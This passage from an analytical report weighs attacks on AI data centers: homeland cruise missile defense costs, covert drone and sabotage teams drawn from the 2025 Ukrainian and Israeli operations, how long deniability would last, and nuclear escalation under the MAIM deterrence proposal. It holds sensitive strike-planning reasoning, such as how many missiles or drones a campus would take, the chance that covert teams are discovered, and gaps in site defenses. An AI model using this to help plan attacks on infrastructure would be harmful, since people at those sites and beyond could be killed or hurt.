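An attacker could defeat even a nationwide defense system by launching from just across the Mexican or Canadian border or from the sea near the coast, according to Sherman (2021), in *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'*. The CBO also questioned whether the threat justified the cost, because an enemy could do more damage more easily with other weapons, such as truck bombs or ballistic missiles.

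A later CSIS study proposed a cheaper design that would defend the lower 48 states for $32.7 billion, according to Inside Defense's *Study: Domestic cruise missile defense system would cost $32.7 billion*. If that figure excludes operating costs, it falls within the CBO's range for the initial purchase, and the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The CSIS plan has five layers, including a mobile force that commanders could move to wherever the danger seemed greatest, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It aims to disrupt an attack throughout the missiles' flight rather than only at the end.

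### Golden Dome in late 2026

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, expects it to cost $185 billion through 2035. He plans two stages, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The first, due by 2028, connects and upgrades existing weapons to deter a "decapitation" strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a small hostile state. The second, due by 2035, adds technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

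Part of the first stage is meant to defend against cruise missiles. In August, Guetlein announced that the first operational site would be Fort Story, on the Virginia coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026). The site is part of an effort to protect East Coast cities, including New York and Washington, from cruise missiles and other advanced weapons. He did not say which weapons would go there or where any other sites would be. New York is more than 400 kilometers from Fort Story, so protecting both cities from low-flying missiles will take a much larger network.

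Congress gave Golden Dome $24.4 billion in 2025. The 2026 appropriations law has no single line for it, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget* identifies funding for related programs: $1.4 billion for missile-warning satellites, $1.7 billion for tracking satellites and $1.5 billion for better homeland interceptors. All three are mainly meant to defend against ballistic and hypersonic missiles.

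Golden Dome's funding for fiscal year 2027 is in doubt. The Pentagon requested $17.5 billion and wanted 98 percent of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by simple majority. Senate appropriators cut the sum to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. The Republican-led committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program, Lawrence (2026) reported on November 19 in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*.

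Democrats won the November elections and will take control of Congress in January. An investment firm's analysts concluded that Republicans had lost their chance to pass the defense budget by simple majority (UA.News' *The Democrats' victory has jeopardized Trump's multibillion-dollar defense projects, according to Axios*). Guetlein had already warned that the effort would probably end without the added money (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*). But his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with reconciliation money the program had already committed (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

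### Whether it can work

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do roughly what Trump's order describes would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published its design, so the CBO based its estimate on one of its own. More than 60 percent of the cost comes from 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which together could engage only ten long-range missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

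Guetlein rejects such estimates. He told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the gap between $185 billion and $1.2 trillion exists because the administration "is not actually building what the executive order described", as he told Defense One (2026).

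Harrison is probably right. The first stage is much smaller than the order called for, and Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with space interceptors if they cost too much, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome" al lui Trump riscă să aibă*.

Critics also doubt that the technology will work, however much is spent on it. The Cato Institute, which wants Congress to end the program, cites an estimate that the United States has spent about $500 billion on ballistic missile defense over seven decades "with little to show for it". Guetlein says that all the necessary technology exists.

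Most of this dispute has little to do with cruise missiles. The CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion without the space interceptors, which would attack ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to KTVU's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*. The CBO's design assigns cruise missile defense to 35 regional sectors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. These sectors would rely mostly on existing weapons, so the doubts are more about how many can be fielded, and how quickly, than about whether they can work.

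Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7800 Space Interceptors* (2026) puts the cost of all 35 sectors at $187 billion over 20 years, or about $5.3 billion each. Each sector would have 24 small radars, some on towers. If the antennas were 30 meters up and the radars' coverage areas didn't overlap, the 840 radars nationwide could just about cover the country against a missile flying at 91 meters.

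Each sector would also have 84 Patriot interceptors and 20 SM-6s, the two types that can hit cruise missiles. If the crews fired two at each target, they could engage 52 missiles. In the previous section's example, China fired 40 at each campus, so a sector with one campus would have enough interceptors in total. But an average sector would be about the size of Nevada, and only the batteries near the campus could reach missiles flying toward it.

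The CBO does not expect such a system to stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack. But it thinks the system "might deter or defeat smaller raids" by a major power, possibly during a regional conventional war, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost*. A Chinese strike on a few data centers would be a raid of this kind. According to the same passage, however, a major power might respond by sending more missiles.

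### Defending a few dozen campuses

No public document names an AI data center as a site that the military defends or plans to defend. Trump's order covers "critical infrastructure", which could include data centers but also thousands of power stations, ports and refineries. Data centers in northern Virginia are close enough to Washington to get some protection from the capital's defenses, but the five largest campuses are at least hundreds of kilometers away.

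Protecting particular sites is much easier than protecting the whole country, because the radars and interceptors need to cover only the last few dozen kilometers of a missile's flight. The Patriot is the Army's main weapon for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, a battalion of four batteries with the newest radar costs about $1.8 billion, or about $450 million a battery. With a good stock of interceptors, a battery could cost closer to $1.5 billion, the figure given in the section on the Gulf. One battery at each of 30 campuses would cost about $13.5 billion to $45 billion.

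| Defense | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| One Patriot battery at each of 30 campuses | $13–45 billion to buy |
| Lower 48 states against cruise missiles, CSIS design | $32.7 billion to buy |
| Lower 48 states against cruise missiles, cheapest CBO designs | $75–180 billion over 20 years |
| All 50 states, CBO's 35 regional sectors | $187 billion over 20 years |
| CBO's full system, with space interceptors | $1.2 trillion over 20 years |

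An air-defense battery would add 1.5 to 5 percent to the roughly $29 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus, which is reasonable for what it protects. If 20 hits can wreck the campus, preventing each hit is worth far more than the price of two interceptors, although Guetlein is right that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work over the long term.

The supply of Patriot batteries is a tighter limit than money. The Army has 15 Patriot battalions in its active force, or about 60 batteries if each battalion has four. Defending 30 campuses with one battery each would take half of them, and American bases in Asia and the Middle East need them too. The Army plans to add only three battalions, one a year from 2029 to 2031, and at that rate adding 30 batteries would take more than seven years. To save Patriots, it could use NASAMS, which already protects Washington from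 cruise missiles, but it would have to buy those batteries as well.

An air-defense battery at each campus would make an attack considerably harder. By the earlier estimate, 20 to 45 percent of cruise missiles would get through an alert, layered defense, so China would need to fire 44 to 100 to hit one campus 20 times. It would need 22 if the defenders were caught off guard or absent. A single battery without fighters and early-warning aircraft would raise the number by less, but every extra missile would make it harder for China to hide its preparations.

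Defending only the five largest campuses would take about a twelfth of the Army's Patriot batteries, but China could then attack smaller, undefended sites. Losing all five would set American AI back by about two weeks (see the previous section), so the main reason to protect them would be their $128 billion of buildings and equipment.

The Army could also wait until after a first attack to defend the data centers, because Patriot launchers move on trucks. The government would then probably send Patriot batteries to the largest campuses within days and keep fighters in the air, as it did over American cities after September 11.

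### How much distance from the coast helps

A missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour would reach most of Virginia's data centers less than 20 minutes after crossing the coast, and those in Ohio after 37 to 57 minutes. If NORAD began tracking an Ohio-bound missile at the shoreline, a fighter that took off within ten minutes would have about half an hour or more to catch it.

NORAD would often have no track of an incoming cruise missile. A missile flying inland over China has to pass radars and air bases that share what they detect, so it is more likely to be intercepted the farther it flies. Over most of the United States, it could fly just as far without coming near an air-defense missile battery, and perhaps without any military radar following it. An early-warning aircraft overhead could track the missile, but only if it was already flying when the attack began.

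For now, distance from the sea protects American data centers mainly by keeping some of them, such as those in Nebraska and Iowa, out of missile range. It will add little protection for data centers within range, such as those in Ohio, until the United States can track low-flying missiles over land.

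## Covert drones and sabotage teams as a substitute for long-range strikes

An attacker whose missiles can't reach a data center, or can't get past its defenses, might use small drones or agents already inside the country. The target's distance from the coast would then matter little, and the attack would start inside the ring of radars and missile batteries. Ukraine and Israel both used this method against military targets in June 2025.

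### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from inside Russia. The four main bases were between 470 and more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukraine prepared for more than 18 months and launched 117 drones, which cost $600 to $1,000 each.

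Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the bombers that launch Russia's cruise missiles. Independent counts are much lower. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* estimates that the drones destroyed about a dozen aircraft, 11 of them strategic bombers. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counted 15 destroyed aircraft on satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts at least 22, including damaged aircraft. Pettyjohn and Campbell's *‘Spider’s Web’ warning* puts the loss at around 10 percent of Russia's bomber fleet.

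The results also varied a lot by base. Nearly all the confirmed wrecks were at two bases. At a third, drones struck two early-warning aircraft that may already have been out of service. The attack on a fourth base did no known damage to aircraft, and an attempt on a fifth failed before the drones reached it.

Even the lower counts are a serious loss for Russia because it no longer builds some of these aircraft and will struggle to replace them, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2025). Data centers differ because chip factories keep producing replacement chips.

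### Israel's agents inside Iran

Israel's air campaign against Iran began 12 days later. Israeli officials told ProPublica that about 70 commandos inside Iran, all Iranians or recruits from third countries, attacked air defense batteries and missile launchers in the first hours. A second group attacked the next day. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planned the operation for more than a year and reportedly had hundreds of small drones for the attack (FDD, *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’*, 2025).

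A senior Israeli official claimed that the teams destroyed every battery assigned to them, while Iranian media reported that the teams missed their targets and fled. The New Arab's *How Mossad’s network of agents helped Israel strike inside Iran* (2025) reports that Iran's parliament speaker admitted a large share of the attacks came from inside the country. ISW assessed that covert attacks on missile launchers probably hampered Iran's first retaliation.

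The covert teams supported a much larger air offensive. CEPA points out that Israel relied mainly on conventional air power, and its aircraft hit more than a thousand targets.

Israel had also considered sending commandos to destroy the nuclear site at Fordow. Mossad's director, David Barnea, thought the plan was far too risky, and American B-2s bombed the site instead. Fordow is inside a mountain, so it is a harder target for commandos than any data center. But an attacker trying to stop an AI project would have to send teams to dozens of sites.

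### Attacks on power and communications sites

Small groups have also attacked civilian infrastructure in the United States. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at an electrical substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. Investigators have never publicly identified the gunmen.

On Christmas Day 2020, a man set off a large bomb outside an AT&T building in Nashville that housed network equipment. Phone and internet service, including some emergency lines, failed across parts of several states, and most of it returned within about three days. The building remained standing.

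Both attacks needed few people and little money. Neither caused an outage long enough to matter much in an AI race, although the attackers may not have been trying to.

### Small warheads and large buildings

Low cost is the most obvious attraction of a covert attack. At the prices CSIS gives, the 117 Ukrainian drones together cost less than $120,000, compared with $2.6 million for one JASSM cruise missile. But the drone figure leaves out a year and a half of work by one of the world's most experienced drone forces.

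The drones are cheap partly because they carry so little. Each Ukrainian drone had a payload of about 3.2 kilograms. All 117 together carried about 375 kilograms, less than the payload of a single JASSM. In the earlier example, a large campus took 20 hits from weapons with roughly a JASSM's payload. An attacker would need about 2,800 small drones to deliver the same weight to each campus.

That comparison is crude, because a small charge that starts a fire can do far more damage than its weight suggests. This happened to the Russian bombers, some of which were probably full of fuel. On a large campus, though, the fire might burn only one building. *Spectacular Drone Strikes and the Future Sanctuary of the U.S. Homeland* (Poznansky and Sand, 2025) argues that even minimal hardening may defeat such small payloads.

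The Gulf strikes are evidence to the contrary, since a few drones put Amazon's buildings out of service for more than half a year. Drones also damaged three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, according to *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The South Korean outlet Financial News reported that the attacks came within four days and that the last one destroyed thousands of servers. That would be a heavy loss for an ordinary data center, but an AI campus with 100,000 chips has more than 12,000 servers, at eight chips per server.

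Neither case shows what small drones launched nearby could do. Iran's common long-range attack drones carry roughly 40 to 50 kilograms of explosives, more than ten times as much as a Ukrainian quadcopter. It is not publicly clear where the drones that hit Yandex took off, but larger drones launched from Ukraine can reach all three sites.

A trusted employee might do more damage than a drone. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that insiders could sabotage a data center's hardware or software. An April 2025 report, summarized in OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), concluded that sabotage could disable data centers for months. Disabling even one campus for several months would be a success for an attacker, but recruiting an insider takes a long time, and an insider usually has access to only one company's sites.

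### Dozens of sites at once

The chance of discovery rises with the number of teams. Suppose that each team has a 95 percent chance of staying hidden until the attack, and that the teams' chances are independent. Then the chance that all of them stay hidden is

0.95^*n*

where *n* is the number of teams. With 14 teams, the number in each of Israel's two groups, the chance is 49 percent. With 30 teams, one for each site in the earlier example, it is 21 percent. A single arrest might not expose the other teams, but it could put guards on alert across the country.

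Attacking a few sites at a time would avoid this problem, but only the first attack would come as a surprise. Poznansky and Sand compare the two June 2025 operations to sophisticated cyberattacks, which take months or years to prepare and are "burned once deployed." Within three days of Israel's first strikes, Iran said it had arrested at least 28 alleged agents and seized 23 drones near Tehran, according to The New Arab. By June 26, it claimed to have captured 700 people working for Israel (The National, 2025). Many of them may have had nothing to do with Israel, but arrests on that scale make it harder for real agents to operate.

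A covert campaign would have trouble keeping up with new construction. If AI compute kept growing at its recent global rate, a country that lost a tenth of its compute would be only nine days behind schedule a year later.

Covert teams would be more useful supporting bombers, as they did in Iran, than replacing them. Disabling even a few Chinese air-defense batteries could improve the B-2s' chances on the first night. But the United States would then need a covert network inside China as well as the bombers and tankers, and if China discovered the network, the bombers would be at risk too.

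### How exposed each country is

Russia and Iran both have powerful security services, but neither prevented the attacks, so close policing doesn't guarantee safety. However, the attackers had advantages that the United States would lack in China. Ukrainians share a language and much of their culture with Russians. Israel had spent decades building networks in Iran, recruited Iranians who hated their government, and had contacts in all seven of Iran's neighbors.

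American intelligence has a poor public record in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012 and crippled the agency's network there. In 2023, the CIA's director said the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network. Cameras, facial recognition and biometric passports have also made undercover work much harder, according to Caspian Post's *How Mossad Built a Secret Network Deep Inside Iran*, and China uses such technology more widely than almost any other country.

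The United States is easier to enter and move around in. Poznansky and Sand describe it as a big country with a lot of commercial activity and many points of entry. Even its military bases have thin defenses against small drones. In Task & Purpose's *No ‘silver bullet’ against a drone attack like Operation Spider’s Web*, a former senior defense official said that most bases in the country could do little about a surprise attack like Ukraine's. Data centers have even fewer options because their guards are not allowed to shoot down drones. The research group IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the centers are not on track to be secure against advanced attacks by other governments.

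The United States has the advantage in long-range strikes, since China has few ways to hit Ohio with a missile. But a covert attack in Ohio would probably be easier for China than one in Guizhou would be for the United States. China is not publicly known to have carried out physical sabotage in the United States, though, and it would need people willing to do far more than spy.

A successful attack would probably set China back more than the United States, because China has fewer chips and more trouble replacing them. If China's compute grew by only 27 percent a year, as Guizhou plans for 2026, losing a tenth of it would still leave China about four months behind schedule a year later. But the United States would have a harder time than China getting people to the other's data centers.

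### How long deniability would last

The June 2025 operations provide little evidence about whether an attacker could plausibly deny such an attack, because neither Ukraine nor Israel wanted to. Ukraine claimed responsibility the same day, and Israel soon publicized its agents' part in the attack. Each operation was also part of an open war.

In other cases, attribution has taken from days to years. The FBI named the Nashville bomber within two days. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, many Western officials at first suspected Russia. German investigators later suspected a group of Ukrainians, and police made the first arrest in August 2025. Ukraine's government denies any involvement.

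Domestic hostility to data centers could make an attack in the United States harder to attribute, because investigators might reasonably suspect a local extremist if a single building burned. The Soufan Center (2025) found online threats to sabotage data centers. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed one.

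If 20 leading AI campuses burned on the same night, the country attacked would hardly suspect an accident. Few governments have the means for such an attack, and fewer have a motive. Deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also requires the attacker to have warned its rival beforehand that it would sabotage a bid for superintelligence, which would make it the obvious suspect.

A government does not need courtroom proof to retaliate. It might act on intelligence within days, and it might blame the wrong country.

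### Whether a covert attack is less escalatory

A small covert attack might still be less dangerous than an airstrike. It would probably kill fewer people, and a government that did not want a war could pretend not to know who was responsible. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were flying combat missions but kept quiet, partly to avoid pressure for a wider war. If the damage is modest and neither government talks about the attack, both can more easily avoid escalating.

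In *Ungentlemanly Robots*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS warns that attacks launched from inside a country make traditional red lines less credible and let an adversary escalate at low cost. A government that would never send bombers might approve a few drones, and its rival might respond in the same way.

Secrecy probably reduces the risk of escalation when the target is a single building. But an attack large enough to slow a national AI program would be too damaging for the victim to ignore, so secrecy would mostly delay the response. The victim might not even wait for an investigation. In Iran, the covert attacks came just before a bombing campaign, so a government whose air defenses or data centers were attacked from within might reasonably expect bombers next.

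### What governments and operators have done since 2025

In August 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. According to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026), the new rules also affect data centers, and some have begun strengthening their defenses. Russia had 181 data centers in February, mostly around Moscow and St. Petersburg.

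Iran told citizens to watch for covered vehicles and gave them detailed instructions for reporting suspicions, according to Ynet's *Iran rattled after Mossad operation exposes deep intelligence penetration*. China could probably organize a similar campaign faster than the United States.

American counter-drone measures have mostly concerned military bases and the police. The Pentagon set up a joint counter-drone task force in August 2025, four months before Congress passed the police powers described in the previous section. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that American exercises showed that the United States had no unified structure for coordinating federal, state and local responses. Once a drone appeared over a sensitive site, officials had 67 seconds to identify it and decide what to do.

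Defenders would have so little time to respond after a launch that it is better to find the attackers beforehand. Poznansky and Sand think the long preparation gives defenders their best opportunity to do so, and they want the military, intelligence agencies and police to cooperate more closely. They also point to the government's expanded powers to block foreign purchases of land near sensitive military sites. To protect AI campuses in the same way, the government would have to decide which ones count as sensitive.

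The data center industry has become more concerned about physical security. In a survey cited by the American Security Project, 61 percent of professionals named it as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. Government policy has moved more slowly. In November 2026, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) was still urging policymakers to consider physical protection for data centers.

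## How nuclear weapons limit a conventional strike

The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, and China has at least 600. Either country could respond to an attack on its data centers with nuclear weapons. The attacker therefore has to avoid anything that looks like a nuclear strike, or like an attempt to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. But many measures that would help a conventional strike succeed look like one or the other.

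### What the defender sees

James Acton, a physicist who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, describes two errors a government can make when it cannot tell whether an adversary's weapons are nuclear (*Is It a Nuke?*, 2020). It can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, which he calls a false positive, or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, which he calls a false negative.

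In an attack on data centers, the defender would have to work through four steps:

1. A satellite or radar detects missile launches or approaching aircraft. It can measure heat, speed and direction, but it cannot see what is inside a warhead.
2. Officers identify the type of weapon. If it exists only in a conventional version, and they trust their intelligence on that point, much of the danger is over.
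3. They estimate where it is going. This is hardest for a hypersonic glider, which can turn, and for a bomber, which can change its target until it releases its weapons.
4. The country's leaders decide whether to wait for the first explosions, disperse their nuclear forces and put them on alert, or launch before they lose the chance.

Leaders may have very little time to respond. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to cross the Pacific. A Dark Eagle fired from Japan might take a quarter of an hour, and China would need a few minutes of that to detect it and alert a command center.

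The third step is harder because some AI data centers are in the same regions as nuclear missile silos. China has recently built three large silo fields, in Gansu, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. Gansu and Inner Mongolia also have national computing hubs, and Xinjiang may get large AI clusters. A data center in these regions may be hundreds of kilometers from the nearest silo, but a glider flying at five times the speed of sound covers 300 kilometers in a little over three minutes. In the United States, Nebraska has four of the large AI sites on Epoch AI's map, as well as nuclear missile silos and the headquarters of Strategic Command.

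In 2020 Acton thought only the United States and Russia could launch a nuclear response before incoming weapons exploded. China's newer warning satellites and radars may have given it the same ability. These systems make a surprise attack on China's nuclear forces harder, but they also make a false alarm more dangerous, because Chinese leaders could now launch nuclear weapons in response.

Acton worries even more about the period before any launch, which can last for days or weeks. In 2017 the United States flew B-1 bombers near North Korea as a show of resolve. North Korea called one of the flights a "nuclear bomb dropping drill," although the B-1 had lost its nuclear role in 1994. The B-2 does have a nuclear role, and the United States does not keep separate squadrons for nuclear and conventional missions. If it moved B-2s and dozens of tankers toward China, Chinese intelligence would have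 little basis for telling whether they were preparing for a nuclear or a conventional strike.

A defender would still have good reasons to wait. A few warheads cannot disarm a country with hundreds of its own, and a leader who responded to a false alarm with nuclear weapons would start a nuclear war. Hundreds of the missiles Russia has fired at Ukraine were of types that can carry nuclear warheads or have nearly identical nuclear versions, and nobody has responded as if they were nuclear. But Ukraine has no nuclear forces, so its leaders never have to decide whether to use them before Russia can destroy them.

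### The weapons that reach farthest

| Weapon | Nuclear role | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| American B-2 and B-21 bombers | Carry either kind of weapon | All eight Chinese hubs |
| Dark Eagle and Conventional Prompt Strike | None | All eight hubs, from Japan, the northern Philippines or, later, ships |
| Tomahawk | None today | Mainly the coastal hubs |
| JASSM-ER from a B-52 | None, but many B-52s also carry nuclear missiles | The seaward edge of the coastal hubs |
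| Chinese intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead | The same missiles carry nuclear warheads | All large American campuses |
| Cruise missiles from Chinese ships | None publicly known | Many inland sites, once |

Many of the weapons suited to a conventional strike could be mistaken for nuclear ones. The only American weapon available in any quantity against China's inland hubs is a bomb dropped by a nuclear-capable aircraft, and China could repeatedly hit Ohio only with missiles that look like its nuclear ones. The American Dark Eagle missile is an exception, but there are few of them. A Tomahawk is much less likely than a B-2 to be mistaken for part of a nuclear attack, but Acton warned that the American plan for a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile would probably make naval forces ambiguous again. This would be true even if the new missile carried only nuclear warheads,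 because it would share ships or submarines with conventional weapons.

American officials and legislators argued about this problem after 2006, when the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on a few of the Trident missiles carried by nuclear-armed submarines. Supporters wanted to be able to hit targets anywhere, such as a terrorist leader or a North Korean launcher, within about an hour. They thought Russia would not mistake one or two missiles for an all-out attack, especially if American officials telephoned the Russian government first. Opponents answered that Russian officers who saw a Trident launched from a nuclear-armed submarine might not believe the call. Congress refused to pay for the plan, and the Pentagon turned to gliders, which fly lower and can be launched from places other than those submarines.

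Both sides in that debate were thinking mostly about missiles aimed at someone other than Russia. A missile aimed at a Chinese data center would actually be heading for a nuclear-armed country. Washington could call Beijing after launch, giving up little surprise, and might persuade Chinese leaders that the warhead was conventional. But they would have to trust a government that was attacking them.

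### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

The attacker could also damage the defender's nuclear forces even if nobody misidentified a weapon. Conventional and nuclear forces share bases, equipment and communications, which analysts call "entanglement." Acton (2018) points out in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten warning and command systems that serve both kinds of force, including systems in space or far from the fighting. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) describe a war between two nuclear-armed great powers as unlikely but not unimaginable in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*.

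An attack on China's air defenses is a likely way for a conventional strike to threaten its nuclear forces. To open a way for bombers, American forces would jam or destroy radars and command posts, some of which may also help China detect a nuclear attack. In Iran, the United States and Israel began their attack by disrupting communications and killing senior commanders. The same methods could cut Chinese leaders off from their nuclear forces, and leaders who expect to lose contact with those forces have a reason to give them orders early.

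China's missile units are entangled too, because the DF-26 missile has conventional and nuclear versions. American commanders would want to destroy the conventional ones before they could be fired at Guam, and could destroy nuclear ones by mistake. According to Acton, China seems to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, which reduces this risk, but the areas where the two versions operate may overlap. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he describes the opposite error, in which the United States mistakes conventional DF-26s for nuclear ones and wrongly concludes that China has escalated.

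### The trade-off between scale and danger

A small attack is the least likely to start a nuclear war. By the earlier estimate, seven B-2s could disable about four large sites in one night. If China has 30 such sites of equal size, losing four would cut their combined compute by 13 percent. A year later, China would be less than two weeks behind schedule if its compute was growing 3.3-fold a year, or between five and six months behind if it was growing 27 percent a year, Guizhou's target for 2026. A delay of five to six months could matter in a close race, but it depends on slow Chinese growth and on seven bombers getting through defenses that earlier strikes have not weakened.

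The ways to improve on this result would also make the attack look more like general war. Disabling all 30 sites would take 47 B-2 sorties, so most of America's stealth bombers, which are part of its nuclear force, would fly over China night after night. Suppressing air defenses would protect the bombers but would also disable part of China's warning system. Repeat strikes would delay China longer, but before each one its leaders would have to wonder whether it would be aimed at their missiles.

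Firing more than a thousand Tomahawks at the coastal hubs around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou would look like the start of a general war, even though no nuclear version of the missile is in service and it flies too slowly for a surprise attack on distant silos.

Nuclear weapons also restrain the defender, who would risk destruction by using them first. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, though outside analysts debate whether it would keep that promise if its nuclear forces came under conventional attack. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped after four days. A month later, Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A limited strike on a nuclear power therefore does not always lead to nuclear war. But neither India nor Pakistan was trying to keep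 the other from ever acquiring a decisive technology, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to use after its drone attack.

### The reply from MAIM's authors

Proponents of MAIM want states to reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance on what would trigger sabotage, beginning with cyberattacks, and building data centers away from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that much of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would make the race less volatile. They argue that without agreed rules, states would attack earlier and with less warning.

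Hendrycks and Khoja's main threshold for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. If both governments know that crossing this threshold would trigger an attack, the defender is more likely to understand why its data centers were attacked. It still cannot tell whether the next missile carries a nuclear warhead. The attacker also loses surprise when the threshold is public, because the defender can put its air defenses on alert before crossing it.

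Critics doubt that the threshold is clear enough. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts that threshold with a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. No rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be before Washington used nuclear weapons.

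Vagueness may be enough to make a rival cautious, but a government about to bomb needs more precision, because striking too early risks a nuclear war over a project that was never close to success. Political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raised this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja accept it but attribute it to advanced AI in general rather than to MAIM. That may be a fair defense of MAIM, but it does not make an early strike safer.

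Another analyst, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think months to years is more likely. If Abecassis is right, a government might not have time to move the tankers for a bombing campaign. A government that feared this would have to prepare earlier, on weaker evidence.

An attacker could start with a cyberattack, which avoids the problem of identifying warheads. Experience also suggests that governments tolerate a good deal of hacking. In August 2026, for example, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of attacking critical infrastructure and preparing for "potential large-scale destructive operations", according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*. The ministry's spokesperson cited an intrusion at the center that keeps China's official time, but he called for dialogue and made no military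 threat.

Sabotage by hackers is therefore a fairly safe first step, but it does little to make bombing safer. Bombing would be needed only if the sabotage failed, and by then the defender would have been warned and might interpret further intrusions into military networks as preparation for a larger attack.

**Sites away from cities.** Moving data centers to remote places would save lives if someone bombed them. But China's remote places are mostly in the interior, where the silo fields are and where only the more ambiguous weapons can reach. A strike there would give Chinese officers more reason to fear for their nuclear missiles.

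None of the three measures addresses what is at stake for the defender. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. If American leaders bomb China because they believe this, Chinese leaders who also believe it will think the attack leaves them at America's mercy, which would give them more reason to escalate than the loss of expensive buildings alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, meaning risks that could kill at least 100 million people. They think war is especially likely if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They still think deterrence could have a role if governments design it carefully.

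### Chinese reactions to the CNAS report

The Chinese government does not seem to have responded officially to the September 2026 debate. The Foreign Ministry's complaint about hacking came a week earlier and concerned a different dispute.

State media did respond, in a Global Times editorial that called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It presented CNAS as close enough to the US government that its ideas could become policy. The editorial noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and declared that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but it did not threaten a specific response. It also called for international cooperation on AI. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, so the editorial is good evidence of what the party is willing to have published, but it does not commit the government to anything.

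Hu Xijin, the paper's former editor, went much further on social media, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war, attack American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and then hit the United States itself with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. Each missile would cost a few hundred million yuan, or tens of millions of dollars, which he thought China could easily afford. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads before 2030, the year by which the Pentagon expects it to pass that number. He thought this firmness would make war less likely.

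Hu was giving a personal opinion, and nothing suggests that China has adopted his plan. If China carried it out during a war, American officers would see intercontinental missiles launching from China and would have to rely on the Chinese government's assurance that they carried conventional warheads.

Hartung, the American arms analyst who warned of war between nuclear powers, also objected to the reason for attacking. According to Chinese Press, he thought it extremely reckless to bomb data centers over what China might or might not do with them later.

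### Earlier plans to strike nuclear programs

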